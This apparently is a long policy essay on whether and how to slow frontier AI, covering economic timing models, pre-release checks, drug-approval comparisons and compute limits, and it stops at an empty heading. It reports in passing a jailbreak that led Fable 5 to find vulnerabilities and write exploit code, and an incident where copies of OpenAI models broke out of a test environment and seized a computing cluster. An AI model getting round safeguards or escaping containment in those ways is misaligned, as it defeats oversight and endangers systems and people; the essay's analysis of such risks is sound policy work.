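*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) builds option value into a model of a whole economy. Each sector uses either an old, safe technology or a new one whose productivity grows faster. If the new technology turns out to be disastrous, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how powerful the technology has become, and some sectors cannot switch back. Society learns by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come.

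If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should adopt it once

N − O > μλη × [O / (ρ − g₀) + (D − 1)N / (ρ − g₁)]

N and O are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, which grow at rates g₁ and g₀. D is the damage after a disaster, as a multiple of N, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector would be stuck. The left side is the extra output today, and the right side is the chance of being caught by the disaster at that moment, multiplied by the value of everything the sector would lose afterwards.

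As μ falls, the right side shrinks, so adoption begins in the least dangerous sectors and accelerates later. Acemoglu and Lensman give an example with a 20% chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years for it to appear, a 50% chance of being stuck, and damage of one to five times output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8.

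If a technology's potential damage exceeds what it produces, faster growth in its output is a reason to adopt it more slowly. The potential damage grows faster too, and when output is growing quickly, a few years' delay makes little difference to its total discounted value. If the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

Much of the slowness comes from another assumption, that the new technology starts out no more productive than the old. If it starts out 50% more productive, the time to full adoption in the slower-growth example falls to about 29 years.

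In the model, companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. A temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors could change which sectors adopt first, while a uniform tax would only slow adoption across all of them. The model takes technical progress as given and covers only where people should use the results, so it supports friction on risky applications more directly than limits on training.

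### Learning about harm through use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) instead assumes that society learns through use. In his two-period model, full adoption brings a benefit b in each period and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage d. The regulator initially believes that AI is harmful with probability μ. Wider use in the first period makes any harm more likely to be discovered, and full adoption makes its discovery certain.

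If the regulator can reverse adoption, full use in the first period is worthwhile when

b − μd + β(1 − μ)b > 0

where β is the weight on the second period. The last term is the value of carrying on only if AI has proved harmless. Suppose that the damage is four times the benefit and β is 0.9. A regulator who could learn nothing would allow AI only if the chance of harm were below 25%, but one who learns from use would accept up to 39%. (Gans's draft has a sign error in its formula for this limit, so the 39% comes from the condition above.)

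When adoption is irreversible, the value of delay depends on the regulator's starting view. An optimist, who would otherwise allow AI everywhere, may hold some of it back in case bad news arrives. A pessimist, who would otherwise refuse it, may allow a little to learn more about it. Learning in a laboratory never gives either of them a reason to speed up adoption. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* likewise recommends experimenting on a small scale, while people can still limit the damage, instead of pausing.

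Gans wrote mainly about harms such as job losses, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity. He argues that laboratories may miss effects that depend on how people respond over time. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test and still change behaviour more broadly once people use it. A laboratory could also hold back harmless AI if it found that students lose motivation but missed what they later gain from personalised teaching. Gans's model assumes that the regulator always survives the first period, so although it is a good guide to AI in schools, it is a poor guide to extinction, which nobody could discover in time to reverse.

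### Growth against survival

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction faster growth could justify. Society chooses how long to run an AI that makes consumption grow at a yearly rate g and carries a yearly risk δ of killing everyone. It should stop when

v(c) = g / δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6. It is therefore worth starting the AI only if the growth rate is more than six times the yearly risk. As people become richer, v rises, because another year of life gains value compared with another purchase. Eventually it reaches g / δ and the gamble stops being worthwhile.

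How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion. Jones assumed growth of 10% a year and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. With a coefficient of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a total extinction risk of about one in three. With a coefficient of 2, society should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should never start in either case.

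Jones described the two risk figures as "completely made up". He also found that the cautious result has an exception if AI lengthens lives. People may then reasonably accept much larger risks, because additional years lose value more slowly than additional goods.

His simple model leaves out the option of pausing to make AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, added that option, along with growth that continues without AI. Houlden later found a programming error that had hidden some cases in which a pause was the best choice.

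### Timing for people now alive

Longer lives are central to Bostrom's paper, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. People have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would reduce everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving an average of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now instead of never increases life expectancy when

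(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

Society can also wait for a safer launch, so Bostrom built a model of timing. The risk starts at p₀ and safety work lowers it by a fixed proportion each year, at a continuous rate r. Before the launch people die at a rate m₀ of 1/40 a year, and afterwards at a rate m₁ of 1/1,400. The best delay in years is

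t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the result is negative. The formula gives these delays:

| Risk at the start | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

If the starting risk is 50%, the longest delay is justified when progress in reducing that risk is moderate. When progress is very slow, people die waiting for little improvement, and when it is fast, a few years are enough.

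At a starting risk of 20%, waiting is worthwhile under the formula only if the risk is falling by at least 1.9 points a year, compared with 0.07 in the earlier illustration. Most of the difference arises because Bostrom's AI would prevent nearly all deaths, while the AI in the earlier illustration would prevent a tenth of them. But his constant death rate of 2.5% a year also overstates how many people would die during a short delay, since 62 million deaths a year among 8.2 billion people is less than 0.8%.

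The result also depends on how people value the distant future. If they discount later years at 3% annually, the limit for launching now instead of never falls from 97% to about 44% under Bostrom's equations. The limit also differs between people, because the old and the sick have more reason to want an early launch than the young and healthy, who have more time to wait for a safer one.

A more detailed version separates the time before a superintelligent system exists from the time after. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest in the first weeks and months after the system becomes available, when researchers can study it directly. In many cases, the best plan is to move quickly towards the capability and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He also modelled a developer who runs repeated safety tests and decides after each one whether to launch. The developer launches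 earlier if the tests go well and later if they go badly.

This plan depends on being able to study the system safely. The Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation, so a pause that begins only when a dangerous system exists may begin too late. Bostrom also lists ways pauses can backfire. For example, a pause can come so early that people conclude it was pointless and refuse another when they need it.

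In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom called the support for acceleration in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* abhorrent. He rejects Bostrom's conclusion even though he is one of the people now alive, because he is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. In the forum version of the paper, Bostrom advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and said that a full judgement would have to include factors he had left out, such as the risk to humanity's long-term future.

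### Which inputs anyone has measured

Acemoglu and Lensman disagree with Gans mainly about how society learns. Jones's cautious results differ from Bostrom's bolder ones largely because they assume AI brings more goods rather than more years of life. Bostrom's risk-aversion coefficient of 0.26, taken from health economics, applies to years of healthy life, so it does not contradict Jones's coefficient of 2, which applies to consumption.

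| Input | Value in the models | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths today | 170,000 a day | Population statistics |
| Value of a life | About $10 million in the United States | Figure that policymakers use |
| Growth from AI | 0.6 or 1.8 points extra a year (Acemoglu and Lensman); 10% a year (Jones) | A consultancy's forecast; assumption |
| Chance of catastrophe | 20% (Acemoglu and Lensman); 1% or 2% a year (Jones); 1% to 99% (Bostrom) | Twice the median in an expert survey; assumption; a range of possibilities |
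| Chance of being unable to reverse adoption | 50% (Acemoglu and Lensman) | Assumption |
| Lifespan after success | 1,400 years (Bostrom) | Assumption, from the death rate of young adults |
| Speed at which waiting lowers the risk | Varies | Assumption |

Friction is supposed to change the last of these inputs, which nobody has measured. Chen and colleagues measured how far automated researchers could correct ten known faults in small models, but nobody knows how to convert that result into a reduction in extinction risk. Small differences of opinion about this input can change whether a delay seems worthwhile. For example, someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks a year's work would remove one hundredth of it expects a fall of 0.1 percentage points. In the original illustration, that is enough to justify a one-year delay, but not if leakage halves the effect.

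## Checks before a model is released

The most familiar rule for slowing AI development is a safety check that a model must pass before release. In June 2026 the US government cut off users' access to one frontier model and limited the launch of another, without any law written for the purpose. In December, members of Congress still disagreed about what such a law should contain.

### Notice, testing windows, licences and powers to block

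Pre-release checks give governments very different amounts of power. Under a notice rule, the developer must tell the government that a release is coming but may go ahead even if the government objects. A testing window also gives officials or outside experts a set number of days to examine the model before its release. A power to block lets the government stop a release if it finds a reason. A licence requires the government to agree before anyone may release the model, so a release can't go ahead if the government does nothing, whereas it can under a power to block.

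Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine what they call approval regulation, the kind of pre-release check that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies to medicines. The regulator requires a company to run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. The veto improves the tests, because a company that needs approval has a reason to test more and to follow the agency's methods. A company with more products on the way also wants to keep the agency's trust. A fixed testing period without a veto loses much of this effect, because a developer who disagrees with the testers can wait for it to end.

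At the end of 2026 the United States had only a voluntary testing window. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). Developers can offer such models for a review of up to 30 days. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* places the review before public release, but Telegraph India's *Sol searching* places it before release to trusted partners, which would make the public wait longer. The order states that it gives no authority to create licences or permits for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening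 Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

One Senate bill would have given an AI Safety Board access to a model 45 days before release, but opponents blocked it in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing a Reuters report, describes a stronger draft that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating that month. Under the draft, developers of the most capable models would have a duty to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

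The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Republican and Democratic members introduced in the House on 23 July, relies more on continuous oversight than on approval before release. According to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026), large developers would have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they decide whether to deploy a model. The very largest would also have to hire licensed outside organisations to assess their safeguards. Neither requirement means that anyone outside the company must approve a release. The bill does include an emergency power to suspend a model, but only against an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

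In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, went further than the House bill in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposed compulsory outside testing for every model above a compute threshold. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block a model or reverse its release, but only on those four grounds. He used the Federal Aviation Administration as his example because aircraft are also valuable products that can kill many people if they are badly designed.

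Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the mainland public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The process mainly checks what chatbots write. Registration is legally a filing, but it works much like a licence because companies have to wait for a registration number. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. It does not publish refusals, so outsiders cannot calculate the pass rate. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that the company had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the process took months. The rule exempts research and internal use, so a company can keep training its next model while it waits.

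| Design | Kind of check | Who examines the model | Time before release | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive order of 2 June | Voluntary testing window | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days | In force |
| Senate bill for an AI Safety Board | Compulsory testing window | The board | 45 days | Blocked in September |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Power to block | In dispute | Not settled | Not law |
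| FRONTIER Act | Published framework and outside assessment | Licensed private organisations | No fixed wait | Not passed |
| Amodei's proposal | Compulsory tests and a power to block | A government agency or authorised private testers | Not specified | Proposal only |
| China's registration | A filing that works as a licence | The company, then the regulator | Often months | In force since 2023 |

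The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress meets in January 2027. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that legislators had no clear consensus on which ideas could become law, or on whether a federal law should override state laws.

### From threshold to verdict

Anyone designing a pre-release check first has to decide which models it covers. The FRONTIER Act uses compute, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations that officials could adjust. A developer can calculate that figure before training begins, but the threshold would miss a smaller model that was just as dangerous. The executive order uses hacking ability, which is a more direct measure of the danger, but a model has to be tested before anyone knows whether the rule applies. Because the benchmarks are classified, developers may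 also struggle to predict the result.

Deciding when a model counts as new is harder still. Carpenter and Ezell observe that developers and customers can change a model's behaviour by training it further or connecting it to software that lets it use tools. If every change needs approval, the regulator will receive more applications than it can handle. If only the first version needs approval, a company can pass with a modest model and improve it later. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both from June 2026, illustrate the difficulty. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and Mythos 5 has fewer. A rule based on compute would treat them as one product, although only Fable 5 was meant for the public.

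The developer has to submit more than a model. Testers need to try the model with its safeguards on, to learn how well they work, and with them off, to learn what a thief or a user who got round them could do. A drug company sends the FDA a huge dossier on its trials, but Carpenter and Ezell found that AI developers documented their tests inconsistently and sometimes not at all. A rule that relied on developers' own records would therefore first have to standardise them.

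The Senate negotiators were fighting over who should do the testing. A government agency has no reason to please the developer, but it needs scarce and expensive staff. Carpenter and Ezell note that US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nobody has proposed anything close to that for AI. Licensed private testers could grow faster. But if the developer chooses and pays them, as under the FRONTIER Act, they have a reason to be lenient, and the licensing agency has to check their work. Amodei would accept either arrangement, with the government inspecting any private testers.

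The length of the testing window is partly a guess about how long it takes to find faults. Even with 45 days, testers might have missed the dangerous abilities of GPT-4 that they found only after two months. The window need not delay release by its full length, because testers can start on early versions of a model while the developer is still finishing it. Early testing works better for finding abilities than for checking safeguards, which developers often change shortly before launch.

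A check before release also needs a pass mark, and China has set precise ones. Its 2024 guidance requires at least 90% of a sample of a model's answers to be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. The 5% limit discourages companies from passing by making a chatbot useless. China can set these thresholds because officials can list in advance what they don't want a chatbot to write. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways in which a model might help with an attack or escape control. Amodei's standard of "unacceptable risks" leaves most of the decision to judgement, which is why he also wants protection against political favouritism.

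Finally, the law has to specify whether a model can be released if the reviewer misses the deadline. The United States has tried both rules with medicines. Under a 1938 law, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. When the application for thalidomide arrived in 1960, the reviewer Frances Kelsey had to keep declaring it incomplete to prevent automatic approval, until evidence from Europe showed that the drug caused severe birth defects. Congress abolished automatic approval in 1962, so a slow reviewer can now keep a good drug off the market by doing nothing.

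Deadlines may lead reviewers to rush even when missing one doesn't trigger automatic approval. In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA officials disputed some of the data, and the researchers corrected it but kept their main conclusion. If that conclusion holds, a 30-day limit on AI reviews could lead to rushed approvals just before the deadline. A better rule might let the reviewer extend the deadline once by giving written reasons, and allow the model to be released automatically if the reviewer gives none. The Senate draft lets companies go to court, but that would help them less because a case could easily last longer than the model's commercial life.

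### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

Neither intervention in June 2026 followed such a procedure. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5 to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

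On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic by letter that any foreign person would need a licence to access either model. He relied on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Only ten days before the letter, the president's order had disclaimed any authority to license AI models.

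The letter allowed Americans to keep using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone worldwide. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* called export controls a blunt tool, and the shutdown is a good example of why. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

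The most direct result was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests and blocks them. Anthropic says that in over 99% of cases it stops the method Amazon reported, but that it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It's less clear that this denied attackers anything they needed. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had an interest in winning the dispute. But government testers examined both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong.

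The suspension was meant to protect computer systems, but for two weeks it also kept the Glasswing partners from using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in them.

The more lasting gains were in procedure. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff to help them. It also began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate the seriousness of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Under the draft, the score depends on four things: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would have scored very low on the first. An agreed scale might have prevented the suspension, or at least given both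 sides specific criteria to argue about.

OpenAI showed its GPT-5.6 models to the US government before launch and, at the government's request, released them on 26 June only to a small group of partners. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the group at around 20 organisations. The Indian Express' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* reported that OpenAI sent the government a list of customers and received feedback on it, though the criteria remained unclear. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

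OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but this was difficult because on 26 June its main rival's best public model was still offline on government orders. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI accepted the preview as a short-term step but argued that this kind of process should not become the default. According to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety tests, but he did object to "the government picking the customers".

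His distinction is useful because a test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models, could have revealed a fault that affected every user. A list of approved customers only made sense if the government thought the model too dangerous for general use, and it gave officials a way to favour some companies over others. It is also hard to tell what the 13 days achieved. OpenAI had already used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated attempts to break the safeguards, and Engadget's account of the extra tests mentions no fault they found. The tests may have given officials justified confidence in the model, which has some value, but users could not see what that confidence was based on.

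### What a week of delay costs

The policy writer Dean Ball gave the clearest economic argument against the way the government handled GPT-5.6, in a post quoted by Willison (2026). He argued that a company spends an enormous sum on training a frontier model and recovers much of it in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins fall. Every week of delay therefore shortens the most profitable period. Ball added that investors are paying for giant data centres on the assumption that American companies can sell AI to the whole world, and that sales to a hundred approved customers could not cover the cost. He favours pacing in principle but objected to this form of it.

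If the profitable period lasted 17 weeks with steady sales, each lost week would cost about 6% of that period's revenue. The 13 days GPT-5.6 spent in preview would have cost nearly 11%, Fable 5's 18 days about 15%, and a 45-day wait about 38%.

Those figures are based on the period ending on a fixed date, when a rival releases something better. If the rival has to wait 45 days too, the period ends later and the company loses much less. A known delay is also cheaper than a surprise, because the company can schedule its marketing, computing capacity and customer trials around it. Ball's argument is therefore strongest against sudden orders to single companies, as happened in June, and weaker against a uniform rule that everybody can plan for. It becomes somewhat stronger if competitors abroad escape the rule. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5*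 (2026) reports that the suspension was commercially costly, and that critics thought it gave valuable time to Chinese open-source developers.

Companies lose revenue when checks delay a model's release. People who want to slow AI development as a whole might welcome this, but it could also push companies to depend more on investors, or to use the finished model for their own research while they wait to sell it.

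### What drug approval has cost and prevented

In 2026 the White House adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration was considering whether advanced models should be "proven safe" before release, like a drug. The comparison with drugs has a long history in the debate, and both supporters and opponents of pre-release checks use it.

A regulator who approves products can err by approving a harmful one or by delaying or rejecting a good one. A stricter test reduces the first error and increases the second, unless it is also more accurate. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. It would stop 18 dangerous models and 98 safe ones, and let two dangerous ones through. About five in six of the models it stopped would be safe. The test could still be worthwhile if each dangerous model might kill thousands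 and each safe one only had to wait a few weeks.

Officials are likely to worry more about the first error. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an article in the newsletter Out of Control responding to Hassett, says that people blame the FDA for a drug that hurts patients but not for the "invisible graveyard" of those who died waiting for a good one. Its main example is beta blockers, which treat high blood pressure and heart disease. The FDA approved one of them, propranolol, in 1968, three years after patients in Europe could get it, but not for high blood pressure or angina until 1978. The article attributes thousands of deaths a year to such delays, and says broader estimates for all drugs run to tens of thousands a decade.

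Estimates of this kind are hard to make. In a well-known one from the 1970s, the pharmacologist William Wardell calculated that practolol, another beta blocker, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Doctors in Britain, which had approved practolol, discovered that it damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in 1975. The FDA's caution had kept a useful treatment from Americans but had also protected them from these injuries.

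The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the US market fell by more than half after a 1962 law required proof that drugs worked. He concluded that the law had harmed patients more than it helped them. The number of new drugs also fell in Britain, though by less, and Britain had no such requirement at the time. The law therefore probably explains only part of the American decline.

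Thalidomide is the most famous case of harm that approval prevented. More than 10,000 children worldwide were born with severe defects after their mothers took the drug. The FDA counted only 17 in the United States, where Kelsey had kept it off the market. Companies also abandon most of the drugs they begin to test in people, some because they are unsafe and many because they do not work. Some of those drugs would have hurt patients if trials had not been required, so approval has also prevented harms that are as invisible as the deaths it causes.

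Approved products can still turn out to be dangerous. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its manufacturer withdrew it five years later because it raised the risk of heart attacks. A study led by the FDA scientist David Graham estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

Evidence that compares the harm from slow approval with the harm from approving unsafe drugs is rarer. From 1992, fees from drug companies paid for more FDA reviewers and quicker decisions. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster access saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Even on extreme assumptions, patients lost no more than about 56,000 years of life to drugs that the FDA approved in that period and companies later withdrew for safety reasons. This is good evidence that the FDA had been too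 slow, but it does not support abolishing approval, because the drugs still had to pass the same trials and the agency saved time by hiring people.

How cautious a drug regulator should be also depends on the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat compared the usual trial standard, which accepts a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work, with the standard that would do least harm overall. For pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and has few treatments, the best figure was about 24% to 28%. For prostate cancer it was between 1% and 2%, so the usual standard was too lenient for that disease. By the same reasoning, an AI regulator should not set a single pass mark for every risk, and should be much stricter about help with biological weapons than about help with minor fraud.

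In one respect, these figures exaggerate the downside of a safety gate for AI. Drug trials take years largely because companies have to prove that a drug works, and none of the American designs would require an AI developer to prove that its model is useful. Amodei says drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through regulation, roughly 60 times as long as a 45-day review. (In the same essay he asks for faster approval of drugs that AI helps to design.) But AI models also become obsolete much sooner than drugs. Out of Control estimates that they last 10 to 15 months, and by that estimate a 45-day review would take up 10% to 15% of a model's life.

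### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Carpenter and Ezell ask what makes drug approval possible, and take no position on whether it is worthwhile. The regulator knows which molecule it is judging and which company is responsible for it. It can observe the trials, and scientists have spent decades learning where to look for harm. Liver damage, for example, is a common danger with known signs and a measurable probability. Doctors, insurers and courts also help control how patients use the drug. AI lacks several of these conditions, although Carpenter and Ezell think it could acquire some.

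The first difficulty is that a general-purpose model has no single intended use. The FDA can weigh a cancer drug's side effects against its benefits to people with that cancer. A frontier model may write code for both a hospital and a criminal, so a verdict on the whole model has to average over uses that nobody can list. Testers can only try situations that somebody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests of banks before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Amodei's restriction to four dangers makes testing more manageable, but it leaves out every other danger.

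Out of Control raises a legal difficulty with a general duty to prove a model safe. AI models produce text, and American courts are very reluctant to let the government forbid speech in advance. A narrower rule about help with weapons would probably have a better chance in court.

The second difficulty is that AI models and their uses can change after testing. An approved pill has the same chemistry a year later, and what doctors learn from one patient applies to others. A developer can alter a model's safeguards within days, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and customers can build the model into products that the testers never saw. Evidence about one version may not hold for the next. Drug regulators try to learn about later harms by ordering further studies after approval, but companies often fail to finish them. One study that Carpenter and Ezell cite found that, for drugs approved in 2008,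 companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments five years later.

A company can correct a hosted model for all its users at once, which a drug company cannot do with pills it has already sold. If someone monitors models for problems after release, a regulator could reasonably ask for a short review of hosted models and a longer one for equally capable open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

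AI also has some features that make regulation easier. Training a frontier model takes so much compute that cloud providers, or officials who monitor data centres, might detect an undeclared training run. Few companies can afford this, so a regulator can watch each one more closely. Carpenter and Ezell warn that both advantages may shrink as cheaper methods let smaller organisations build capable models.

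The third difficulty is the most serious for pre-release checks. An unreleased model can do harm, as the Hugging Face attack showed, and someone can steal its parameters, whereas an unapproved drug on a laboratory shelf rarely hurts anyone. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should begin earlier, before a large training run or before a data centre is allowed to hold such a model.

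## Limits on the speed of development

A release gate leaves a company free to build, store and use a model that nobody outside the company has approved. In Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), a commentator defends this arrangement, arguing that research and investment should continue at full speed and that models should be checked before they reach the market, as medicines are. Supporters of earlier limits think that a frontier model can do serious harm before then, so they want rules on how quickly companies may develop more capable models, including those they don't plan to sell.

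### Why a release gate can come too late

A company that finds its new model dangerous can decide not to release it, but the model still exists on the company's computers. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development* warns that someone could steal it or release it by accident. The article's example is LLaMA, which Meta gave only to approved researchers in 2023 and which was on the open internet about a week later. Someone with permission to use the model probably leaked it, so the case is better evidence about restricted release than about security inside a company.

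Unreleased models can also cause accidents. According to IFP, several copies of OpenAI's models worked together in the Hugging Face attack to break out of their test environment, and took over one of the company's computing clusters before they attacked anyone outside. California and New York both require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that cover internal models, but IFP found that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. The FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours and regular confidential reports on the risks of internal use. These reports would give the government more information about companies' internal work without slowing that work.

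A release gate is least able to address the danger of faster research. ChinaTalk notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models private for months, when they can use them to build better ones. A longer wait before release would give them more time to do so, and IFP fears that the growing gap between private and public models could give one company a dangerous advantage in hacking or persuasion.

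### Reserving compute for customers and safety

In August 2026, AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published proposals for slowing frontier development in the United States. The simplest would make companies devote all their compute to outside customers, which would halt frontier training. The group regards this as a stopgap, and the government would replace it with either a rule about compute or one about the age of the models companies use in research. A limit on risk could follow once there were people able to enforce it.

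Under the compute rule, each company would have to use at least 70% of its compute on inference for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that it publishes. That would leave no more than 5% for capability research, including training runs, experiments and the AI systems that carry them out. Larsen and Dean's hypothetical company, which devoted 64% of its compute to capability research, would have to cut that share by a factor of almost 13. It could sell most of the freed compute to customers, so the rule would hurt its revenue much less than a shutdown would.

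Auditors with the same access as a trusted employee would check that the company used its compute as it claimed. AI Futures Project thinks interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties for cheating were harsh.

Leicht says that input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but he thinks they are also fairly easy to game. A company could sell inference to a friendly firm, which would use it to generate training data and sell the data back. All of that inference would count as service to an outside customer. The company could also train its next model on records of what customers did with the current one. AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. Auditors would then have to trace where training data came from as well as count chips, so the limits would lose some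 of the simplicity that made them attractive.

The 25% floor for safety would also be hard to apply, because research often improves safety and capability together. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that safety researchers helped develop, also made chatbots useful enough to sell. A regulator would have to classify such work while knowing less about it than the company did.

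AI Futures Project would avoid relying on the classification by making companies publish the code and results. A company that used the reserved compute for capability research would then pay for all of it and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might protect their best methods by keeping them out of the safety experiments, which would make the research less relevant to frontier models. The classification problem would remain, but the group suggests limiting the harm from mistakes by starting with a floor of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies misused all of it. Auditors could approve exceptions to publication, and the government could raise the floor if the research proved useful.

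To estimate the slowdown, AI Futures Project assumed that the floors would apply once AI could fully automate software engineering, a milestone it calls Automated Coder. It also assumed that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, doubling the effective share for capability research to 10%. In its projections, a fixed share slows progress, but most of the extra time comes while models are still relatively weak. The projections depend on guesses about how fast automated research would go, so this pattern is more informative than any estimate of the delay in months.

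The delay may also be shorter than a 13-fold cut suggests. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute falls behind less than one might expect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) focuses on how fast compute grows. It measures capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Under the paper's model, if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

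Limiting research to a fixed percentage of total compute cuts research compute once but does not slow its later growth. If Larsen and Dean's company tripled its total compute every year, then after a little over two years, 5% of the total would be as much compute as the original 64%. The rule would weaken quickly unless the government adjusted the floors as it measured progress, which AI Futures Project wants it to do.

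### Using older models for research

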